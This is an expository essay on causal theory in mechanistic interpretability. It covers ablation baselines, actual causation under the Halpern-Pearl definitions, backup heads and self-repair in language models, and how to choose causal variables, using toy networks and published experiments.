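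Resampling raises a further difficulty because it compares a component's actual value with a whole class of values. Robert Northcott argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that a causal claim with such a contrast is well defined only if all members of the class would have led to the alternative effect, or none would. Three draws in four meets neither condition. One can split the class and say that H1's being 1 rather than 0 caused the answer, or report the proportion, which depends on the set of inputs as much as on H1.

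### The contrast in the output

The output measure determines E\*. Mean ablation lowers Y from 0.01 to 0.0025. Resampling gives 0 three times and 0.01 once, which also averages 0.0025. H1's average effect on Y is therefore the same under both baselines, even though resampling usually changes the answer and mean ablation never does.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, its *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared ways of measuring the effect of a patch. In their main test, which is a standard one, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The *logit difference* is the score of "Mary" minus that of "John", so it contrasts "Mary" with "John". The probability of "Mary"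 compares it with every other token. The KL divergence compares the model's whole set of probabilities with the original set.

An attention head that raised the scores of all names equally would raise the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda count this in favour of the logit difference, since such a head isn't part of how the model picks the right name. On the contrastive theory, the head helps to explain why the model produced a name rather than a verb, but not why it produced "Mary" rather than "John".

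Probability can also understate large changes when it is near 0 or 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem near 0 when they studied two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name. They restored one head at a time in a run on an altered prompt, where the right name had a probability of only 0.03. Restoring either head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, and their threshold for detecting an effect was a drop of about 0.027. They detected only one of the two heads using probability, but both using the logit difference.

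However, logits also have limitations. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that probabilities, unlike logits, show whether a change is specific to the tokens of interest or whether the scores of the whole vocabulary have moved together.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Patching can run in two directions. A prompt is clean if the model shows the behaviour on it, and corrupted if it doesn't. Researchers can copy a value from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, or copy a value from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising, and use two small circuits to show that they are not symmetric.

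In the first circuit, C is on only if A and B are both on. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. Breaking A alone in the clean run turns C off, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run leaves C off, because B is still off. In the second circuit, C is on if either A or B is on. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run turns C on, but breaking A alone in the clean run leaves C on, because B is still on.

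Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that breaking a component tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour, and restoring it tests whether it is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back. A figure caption in the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* swaps these labels. The caption is mistaken, because A is necessary in the first circuit and only breaking reveals it.

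The experiments show that a component is sufficient or necessary only under particular conditions. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and produces the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. The neuron is sufficient given that value, but it could not do the task without the head. Necessity also depends on the alternative value chosen for the component. In the equality network, on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, H1 is necessary if its alternative value is 0, but not if it is 0.25.

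Woodward's criterion M\* explains the asymmetry because it makes every causal claim relative to background circumstances. Breaking a behaviour tests a claim against the background of the clean run, while restoring it tests a claim against the background of the corrupted run. The other components have different values in the two runs, so neither result implies the other.

Two related tests either remove a set of components or keep only that set and remove everything else. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used both on two Llama models, with zero as the baseline. In the larger model, keeping only a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" preserved behaviour well, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing the heads of the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that keeping only a few heads can appear to succeed because the other heads are redundant or were interfering. *From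 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly asks for a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### How the choice has changed conclusions

Researchers had not agreed on a baseline by 2023. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some projects used zeros, some used means, and others used values from another input. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues had defended the last option, arguing that zeros and means take a network too far from states it can be in.

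Zhang and Nanda showed how much results can depend on the comparison. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a sentence with random noise, then restored groups of layers. They concluded that language models recall facts mainly in their early-to-middle MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL and found the same clear peak, around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with another real one ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower"), the peak no longer stood out. With noise, it was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks, though, the replacement method gave the sharper results.

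Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. In the task with names, certain attention heads normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers swapped one name for the other, this pattern persisted with the roles reversed. When they added noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

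Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to separate these two effects. They call the loss of information *deletion*. They use *spoofing* for cases where the replacement value inserts false information, so that the network treats an input as a different one or as something outside its training data. In the equality network, setting H1 to 0.25 spoofs an unequal pair on eight inputs.

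Their remedy is to replace a component A with the constant

a\* = the value a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X)),

where M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with A set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No method that ignores the input can do less damage. Such a method draws its replacement from some fixed distribution, so its average damage is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. In the equality network, if L counts changed answers, the best constant for H1 is 0, which changes 4 of the 16. Resampling changes 5 on average, and the mean changes 8.

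On the task with names in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage the older methods measured.

Optimal ablation also changed the assessment of a well-known circuit that researchers had worked out by hand for the same task. Under the older baselines, automated searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error, which made the hand-built circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. For factual recall, optimal ablation identified a few important attention layers in GPT-2 XL much more clearly than noise did. Restoring layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%.

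The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters very little. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven language models. In five of them, the performance drops from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. The average activations in these models were close to zero, so the two methods were nearly the same intervention. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

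In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), by contrast, a finding depended on the baseline. Circuits extracted from one band of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that band than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling but in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The zero-ablation result supports this only weakly, because accuracy in the larger models fell to 2% or less, which left almost no room for an advantage to show.

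### Is one baseline privileged?

Zero is the hardest contrast to justify, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with means because zero is arbitrary. Li and Janson make a stronger claim for the optimal constant, which they call the unique answer to the question of what is the best the model could have done without the component. The answer is unique only once someone has chosen the inputs and the measure of damage, L. If L is the squared change in Y instead of the number of changed answers, the best constant for H1 is about 1/3 instead of 0, and it changes eight answers, as many as the mean does.

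Another proposal is to compare a cause with what is normal. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock develop it in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), as part of a theory of what caused a particular event. They add to a causal model a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. C counts as a cause of E only if E does not happen in some situation where C is different and which is at least as normal as the actual one. The more normal that situation is, the better a cause C is.

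A struck match and the oxygen in the air were both necessary for a fire. We blame the match because it would have been normal for the match not to be struck, but not for the oxygen to be missing. If the fire started in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, we might blame the oxygen. Norms of conduct affect these judgments in a similar way. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant took the last pens from a desk, though only the assistant was allowed to take them. Participants agreed that the professor had caused the resulting problem but disagreed that the assistant had.

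Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the objection that this makes causation subjective. They reply that the equations of a causal model are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. We use norms only when we single out what was responsible for an outcome, and people can give reasons for or against a choice of norms.

In a network, normality counts against a state such as H1 = H2 = 1, which no input produces, but it does not single out one baseline. Halpern and Hitchcock note that "normal" in the statistical sense can refer to the most common value or to the average. Setting H1 to its most common value, 0, changes the answer on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, but setting it to its average, 0.25, doesn't. What is normal also depends on which inputs the network receives. If the first pair were always 1, 0, then 1 would be H1's normal value.

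Schaffer's theory suggests that we do not need a privileged baseline. Our interests determine which contrasts we have in mind, but once the contrasts are fixed, what counts as a cause does not depend on our interests. H1's being 1 rather than 0 caused the answer "different" rather than "same", but its being 1 rather than 0.25 did not. These claims are consistent, and anyone can check both by running the network. Like "Anna is taller", "H1 caused the answer" is incomplete until we add the comparison, but adding it does not make the claim arbitrary.

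Some philosophers deny that contrasts are part of the meaning of causal claims. David Lewis held that every contributing factor is a cause, and that the conversation determines only which ones are worth mentioning. Schaffer objects that people call the claim "setting the switch to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive" false, rather than true but irrelevant. Interpretability researchers can leave this dispute open, since both sides can accept what an experiment shows if the report gives the component's two values and the output for each.

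A stated baseline can still be the wrong one for the researcher's question. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, and looked for the components that produce operators such as the sine. As a preliminary check, the researchers resampled every component at once, which ought to have destroyed the behaviour, but the model still produced the sine about as well as before. The replacement values evidently still carried the information the model needed, so if resampling a single component had changed nothing, that would not have shown whether the component mattered.

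## What caused this particular output: redundancy and backup components

A component can matter to a behaviour in general without contributing to a particular output. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the equality network outputs "different". H2 matters in general because it detects first pairs of the form 0, 1, but on this input it is 0, and raising it to any positive value does not change the output. H1 did contribute, since setting it to 0 changes the output to "same". H3 also contributed by staying at 0, since setting it to 1 would have changed the output to "same".

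Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes *type causality*, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from *actual causality*, as in David's thirty years of smoking causing his cancer last year. The claim that a circuit carries out a task is about type causality, while the question of why a model gave one particular answer is about actual causality.

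### Where the but-for test fails

In a simple test of actual causation, courts ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. For a network, the equivalent question is whether the output would have been different if a component's activation had been different. A single ablation tests this for one alternative value of the activation.

The test fails when causes are redundant. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw breaks the bottle, but without it Billy's rock would have done so. Philosophers call this *preemption*, in which one cause acts and a backup would have acted in its absence. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, they call it *overdetermination*.

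Two tiny networks reproduce these cases. Each has an input x and two units, A and B, and outputs "yes" if A + B is above 0. In both, A = x. In the backup network, B = max(0, x − A), so B switches on only if x is 1 and A is 0. In the duplicate network, B = x. The table gives the results for x = 1.

| Intervention | Backup network: A, B | Answer | Duplicate network: A, B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
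| none | 1, 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| set A to 0 | 0, 1 | yes | 0, 1 | yes |
| set A to 0, hold B at its actual value | 0, 0 | no | 0, 1 | yes |
| set A and B to 0 | 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 | no |

Setting A to 0 changes neither network's answer. The but-for test therefore does not count A as a cause in the backup network, even though A was the only active unit. In the duplicate network, the test counts neither unit as a cause, which would imply that nothing inside the network caused the answer.

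### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 to deal with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler than both. Let X be one or more variables, x the values they actually had, and φ the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions, which Halpern labels AC1 to AC3:

1. X = x and φ both actually hold.
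2. There are alternative values x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that φ fails if we set X to x′ while holding W at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test when W is empty. In the backup network, we put B in W and hold B at its actual value, 0. Setting A to 0 then changes the answer to "no", so A's being 1 caused the "yes". B's being 0 did not, because no value of B produces a "no" while A is 1. If the outcome were "A + B is exactly 1", B's being 0 would also be a cause. Suzy's throw counts as a cause in the same way as A's being 1, once the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle.

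In the duplicate network, changing A while holding B at its actual value of 1 still gives "yes". Only changing both units gives "no", so the pair is the cause, and A and B are each *part* of a cause. If a "yes" instead required both units, each would be a cause by itself.

Any of these patterns can occur when contributions differ in size. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is. If it takes 50, the two together are a cause, but neither is by itself. A unit that compares the sum of its inputs with a threshold works the same way, so which inputs count as causes can depend on the threshold as well as on the inputs.

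The older versions of the definition allowed W to take values it did not actually have. This made A and B separate causes in the duplicate network, but it also counted some events as causes that should not be. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. The 2001 version made A's loading a cause of the death, because one could suppose that B had fired and C had not. The 2015 version avoids this, though Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) develops twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's.

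Some causes seem more important than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one vote matters, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In the duplicate network, A and B each have responsibility 1/2, although ablating either one alone would give it a score of zero. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility.

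The measure is less clear for preemption. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2, since one must suppose that Billy did not throw. But their formal definition counts only variables whose values change. Holding "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value changes no values, so k is 0 and Suzy's responsibility should be 1. By the same reasoning, A has responsibility 1 in the backup network.

### Self-repair in language models

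Kevin Wang and colleagues found an early example of this redundancy in language models in 2022, when they described the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in the "John and Mary" task, known as indirect object identification. Three "name-mover" attention heads help write the name to the output. If researchers remove them, eight backup heads make up for much of the loss.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name is normally 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each one separately did in total. The backup heads were already contributing before anyone intervened, unlike B in the backup network, so this is not a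 pure case of preemption.

In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda traced such *self-repair* partly to layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. They traced another part to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

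Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that calling it repair is misleading. Suppose a unit A contributes 1 to the output and a later unit C always contributes −0.6 times A's contribution, for a total of 0.4. Removing A also removes the signal C was opposing, so the output falls by only 0.4. This looks as if C had repaired most of the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit like C a *counterweight*.

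To tell a counterweight from a backup that switches on, they varied the strength of the intervention. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed at each step. If λ is 1 at the normal value and −1 at the opposite one, a unit's contribution was roughly

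E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that unit (with a separate "own" for true and for false statements). The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units, and negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. Lines that the team fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others to within a median of 9% of each unit's range. Rescaling by layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

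However, a straight line is weak evidence against backups, because B also rises in a straight line in the backup network as A falls from 1 to 0, even though B is inactive in the normal run. Many of the 81 units already opposed the verdict before any intervention, which is stronger evidence against backups, but others were inert. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

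*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in the same model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information one by one, the backup response grew and other heads' suppression of the answer faded almost to nothing. Blocking only the direct signal from the removed heads to the selected backups did not reproduce the backup response. A single mechanism therefore seems unlikely to account for every case, even if weaker suppression explains much of what earlier researchers called repair.

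### Dependence does not always carry along a chain

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research takes counterfactual theories of causation for granted and inherits two of their problems. First, tests of single components systematically miss redundant causes. Second, dependence is not always *transitive*: C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would still have survived if there had been no boulder.

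The equality network has such a chain. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, H1 is 1 because the 1 comes first in the first pair. If the order were 0, 1, H1 would be 0. The answer "different" depends on H1, but reversing the pair doesn't change the answer, because H2 then produces it instead of H1.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern's later work that together guarantee transitivity: A must be able to produce every value of B, and every path from A to C must go through B. Large networks rarely meet them, because many neurons influence each one and many paths connect distant layers. Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive if B were a bottleneck, such as everything one layer passes to the next, but a bottleneck guarantees only the second condition. H1 and H2 together are a bottleneck between the order of the pair and the answer, but the answer depends on whether both units are 0, and reversing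 two unequal digits can never make them both 0.

Many methods for building circuits keep only components that noticeably affect the output. Because of non-transitivity, these methods can leave out the steps that produce an important intermediate feature. Samuel Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. It included a layer 3 feature for "the next item", but nothing that explained how that feature arose. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the outcome, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than the general behaviour. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some locally important components, and using varied data to decide which.

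The order of the pair is a difficult case for Halpern's definition as well. If we hold H2 at its actual value of 0 and reverse the pair, H1 drops to 0 and the answer becomes "same". The order therefore counts as a cause of "different", although the network gives that answer for either order. Halpern gets a similar result for a train that can reach its destination by either of two tracks. He rules it out by appealing to what is normal, because a train does not normally stay off the track to which the switch directs it. But holding B at 0 in the backup network is abnormal too, since B always switches on when x is 1 and A is 0. The same appeal could therefore also rule out A as a cause of the "yes".

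### Objections to Mueller

Mueller argues that finding most of the components may not be enough, because the omissions need not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss the components that carry those kinds in particular. This is plausible, but Mueller offers no evidence about which kinds they might be. The name task does show that a test can miss a whole group of heads with the same role.

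A second objection is that these puzzles concern causes that either act or don't, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller answers that graded effects also fade along chains, and that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong to a circuit. The objection succeeds in the duplicate network, where removing A lowers A + B from 2 to 1, so measuring the sum instead of the answer reveals A's effect. It would fail there if later units capped every sum at 1. It also fails in the backup network, where the sum is 1 both before and after we remove A, so a graded measure doesn't detect A.

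Mueller concedes much of this. Effects in networks often add up, so each contribution is visible, and by 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Preemption is therefore the better supported of the two worries, but even preemption is a matter of degree, because backup heads contribute a little beforehand.

### Finding redundant causes

As one remedy, Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. Denoising works this way, and would reveal A in the duplicate network. But if we run the backup network on x = 0 and set B to 1, it also answers "yes", although B contributed nothing to the original answer. This test finds components that *can* produce an output, which is useful for a general account but doesn't identify what produced this particular output.

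Researchers can also ablate sets of components together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in all. That is too many to test, so Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time. These searches can miss redundant components, because if two components are perfect duplicates, ablating either one alone has no effect and the search has no reason to select it.

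Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a known set S. They measure the effect of ablating each other component u twice, once with S intact and once with S removed, and rank the components by

growth(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S.

In the backup network, B has no effect on the answer when A is present but determines it when A is removed. The researchers prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant unit. In the name task, their ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method requires just two tests per component, but someone must already know S. The evidence from other behaviours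 is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

Freezing is the closest equivalent to Halpern's second condition. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the normal run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had been compensating. A difference of about 1.7 remained, so the eight backups do not account for all of the logit difference that survived the removal of the name movers.

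However, freezing can create an off-distribution state. With the name movers removed, the backups receive inputs that would normally make them more active, but their outputs are held at their original values. Chockler and Halpern note the same oddity in the bottle example, where Billy throws with perfect aim and nothing is in the way, yet his rock doesn't hit. Removing the backups as well avoids the mismatch between their inputs and outputs, but it also eliminates whatever they contributed before the intervention.

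### A rival account

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, reject the practice of holding other variables at chosen values. They average over all possible values instead, giving each the same weight. For a single outcome, the strength of a candidate cause is

log₂(P(outcome, given the candidate) / P(outcome)),

and the strongest candidate is *the* actual cause. If several are equally strong, a smaller set takes precedence over a larger one that contains it.

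In the duplicate network, three of the four combinations of A and B give "yes". Setting A to 1 raises the probability of "yes" from 3/4 to 1, a strength of 0.415 bits, and B has the same strength. The theory allows only one actual cause for each outcome, so the cause is either A or B, but the theory doesn't determine which. If the network needed both units to give "yes", the pair would be the cause, with a strength of 2 bits. Halpern's definition gives two separate causes where both units are needed and a joint cause where either would do, which Albantakis and colleagues object is backwards. But Halpern's joint cause is the smallest set of units one must change to lose the "yes", while theirs is a smallest set that was enough to produce it. In the duplicate network, one must change both units to lose the "yes", although either was enough to produce it.

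Averaging can miss the causes of a particular output. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, the equality network answers "same" because both pairs are equal. Changing either pair's relation would change the answer, so each is a but-for cause. On the averaging theory, neither is a cause alone, because knowing that one pair is equal leaves the chance of "same" at one half. Albantakis and colleagues reply that only the full set of possible transitions describes a mechanism. This is a good reason to study the other combinations, but averaging discards the fact that the second pair was equal on this input. Their account also covers only direct steps from one state to the next, and they acknowledge that it cannot yet handle some problems about transitivity across several paths.

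### Is a verdict on actual causes necessary?

The rival accounts differ on what to call the cause in the duplicate network, but they agree on the result of every intervention. Anyone who knows the rules for A, B and the answer can work out these results and so answer every what-if question about the output. On Woodward's view, that is enough to explain the output without deciding which unit was *the* cause.

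The verdict that A caused the "yes" in the backup network can mislead an engineer, who might remove A and find that the "yes" remains. To prevent the "yes", the engineer must also know about B, which was inactive. But a list of everything that could have produced the "yes" doesn't identify A as the cause this time. A map of the dependences, together with the actual values of the units, provides both pieces of information, as long as it covers joint changes to A and B as well as single ones.

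But nobody has such a map for a large model, so explanations have to be selective. A definition of actual cause is one principled way to select, but it doesn't make the search easy. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) select differently in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*. For small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they use a logic solver to find a set of pixels that guarantees the network's classification and contains no smaller set that does. This explains a single output without determining its actual causes, but it doesn't show which internal route the network took.

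What counts as an actual cause also depends on which variables the causal model contains. Suppose we describe the duplicate network with three extra variables, "only A is on", "only B is on" and "both are on", and let the answer be "yes" if any of them is true. If we hold "only B is on" at its actual value, false, and set A to 0, the answer becomes "no", so A is now a cause by itself, whereas before it was only part of one. Halpern regards this as a merit, because adding the variables shows that the modeler is interested in how the outcome came about. Albantakis and colleagues object that a model with extra intermediate variables describes a different physical system.

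## Choosing the variables

Woodward's criterion M\* opens with "let X and Y be variables", so we have to choose the variables before we can apply it. The choice can change the result, as it did for A in the duplicate network.

Interventionism excludes some choices of variables. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) point out in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that x and 2x cannot be two distinct causal variables. Similarly, a = H1 + H2 cannot be a third variable alongside H1 and H2, because no intervention can change the sum without changing H1 or H2. Beyond such cases, the theory assumes that the variables are good ones. Dong notes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the standard framework of causal models has no procedure for checking them.

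### True claims about gerrymandered variables

A variable is *gerrymandered* if its values group together states that seem to have nothing in common. The classic example is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then.

We can build such a variable for the equality network. Let G be 1 if the first pair is unequal and x3 is 0, or if the first pair is equal and x3 is 1, and let G be 0 otherwise. The network answers "different" exactly when G and x4 differ, so every way of changing G while leaving x4 alone changes the answer. G therefore causes the answer, even on the stricter version of Woodward's criterion. The rule using G and x4 is also as short as the usual one about two pairs.

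Changing only the inputs would never reveal the problem with G, which appears only inside the network. On the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, all four hidden units are 0, but G is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The hidden layer does not contain the information needed to work out G, so no patch there can set it.

Peter Spirtes showed in 2007 that two quite different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. In *Green and grue causal variables* (2016), Eberhardt takes this to suggest that no set is "correct", and extends the result to systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes. Eberhardt then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can narrow the choice.

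### Woodward's criteria

In 2016 Woodward defended several criteria for choosing variables. The main ones are:

- Manipulating a variable should have a definite effect. Total cholesterol fails here, because its effect on heart disease depends on which kind of cholesterol changes.
- It should be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have.
- Researchers should, where possible, be able to manipulate and measure the variables in practice.
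- The resulting model should be sparse, with each variable depending directly on only a few others.
- The relationships should be stable, which means that they continue to hold when background conditions change.

Most of these criteria apply to a variable only in relation to other variables. Dong adds that a variable can suit one effect and not another, so total cholesterol might be a suitable causal variable for some other health outcome.

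In the equality network, the second criterion favours a and b over their sum s = a + b and their difference d = a − b. Either pair could be used, since each can be calculated from the other. But a and b can take all four combinations of their values, whereas s and d have three values each and only four of the nine combinations are possible. If s is 2, for instance, d must be 0. That every combination is possible is also the condition in Grant and colleagues' theorem about when patching stays within natural states.

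Relabelling a single variable does not create dependence. As Woodward notes, if two variables are statistically independent, any function of the first is independent of any function of the second. On random inputs, a and b are independent, and they remain so if we swap the labels 0 and 1 on a. Dependence appears only when we define new variables that combine a and b, as s and d do.

Whether variables meet the second criterion depends on which changes count as possible. H1 and H2 meet it if a researcher may set each unit to any number, but not if the only states allowed are those that some input produces, because no input makes both units 1.

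### Heads, directions and learned features

In current usage, a neuron is a unit in one of a transformer's MLP layers. Its output is a single number, so an intervention on it is easy to specify. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, and "switching the head off" can mean different things depending on the baseline. Heads can also compensate for one another, so the effect of removing one may change when others are missing. But there are few heads, which keeps the causal model manageable.

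Directions in activation space offer unlimited choice. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why one might need them, using a network that answers "true" only if both its inputs, x and y, are 1. Its two hidden units are

u = x cos 20° − y sin 20° and v = x sin 20° + y cos 20°,

and it answers "true" if u + v is above 1.8. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) and copy in u from a run on (1, 1), hoping to change x from 0 to 1. The answer should become "true", but u + v is only 1.54. Neither unit carries x alone. If we rotate the activations back by 20°, the new coordinates are simply x and y. Copying the first of these gives u + v = 1.88 and the answer "true".

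Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation for a variable the researcher has hypothesised. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and uses a simpler causal model to work out what the answer should be if the variable had its source value and everything else stayed as in the base. It then rotates the network's activations, copies a fixed number of the new coordinates from source to base, rotates back and continues the run. If the network's answer differs from the predicted one, DAS adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many pairs of inputs. The network's weights never change. If DAS copies only one coordinate, it has learned a single direction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns how many coordinates to copy.

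Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network they had trained to do the equality task with arbitrary objects in place of 0s and 1s. When the causal model had one variable for each pair's relation, the best rotation gave the predicted answer in 100% of swaps, while the best groups of neurons found by exhaustive search gave it in 60%. A rival model, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, also solves the task, but no rotation for that variable scored above 55%, where guessing would score about 50%. The experiment could therefore distinguish between two choices of variable that fit the network's ordinary behaviour equally well.

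Even a perfect score does not guarantee that the researchers have named the variable correctly. In the language model BERT, DAS found coordinates that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping them gave the predicted output every time. A second rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

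Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason to doubt directions. Researchers often *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations, and many assume that a larger multiple of the vector produces more of the same concept. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Such a direction meets M\*, but it would be wrong to describe it as the amount of one thing. To the objection that vectors optimised to do this are unnatural, Hewitt replies that nobody has defined naturalness, and that the usual ways of finding directions, such as subtracting average activations, are no more natural. Hewitt allows that other directions may behave as expected.

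With a sparse autoencoder, the variables are features learned by an auxiliary network. Each feature is meant to correspond to a single concept, but the set of features depends on how the autoencoder was designed and trained, and the autoencoder reproduces the original activations only approximately.

### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons seemed *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. In the best-known case, one neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons stores them as overlapping directions. If so, changing one neuron disturbs many features at once, which makes it a fat-handed intervention on any one of them.

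In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network with almost no easily interpreted neurons in its last layer. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

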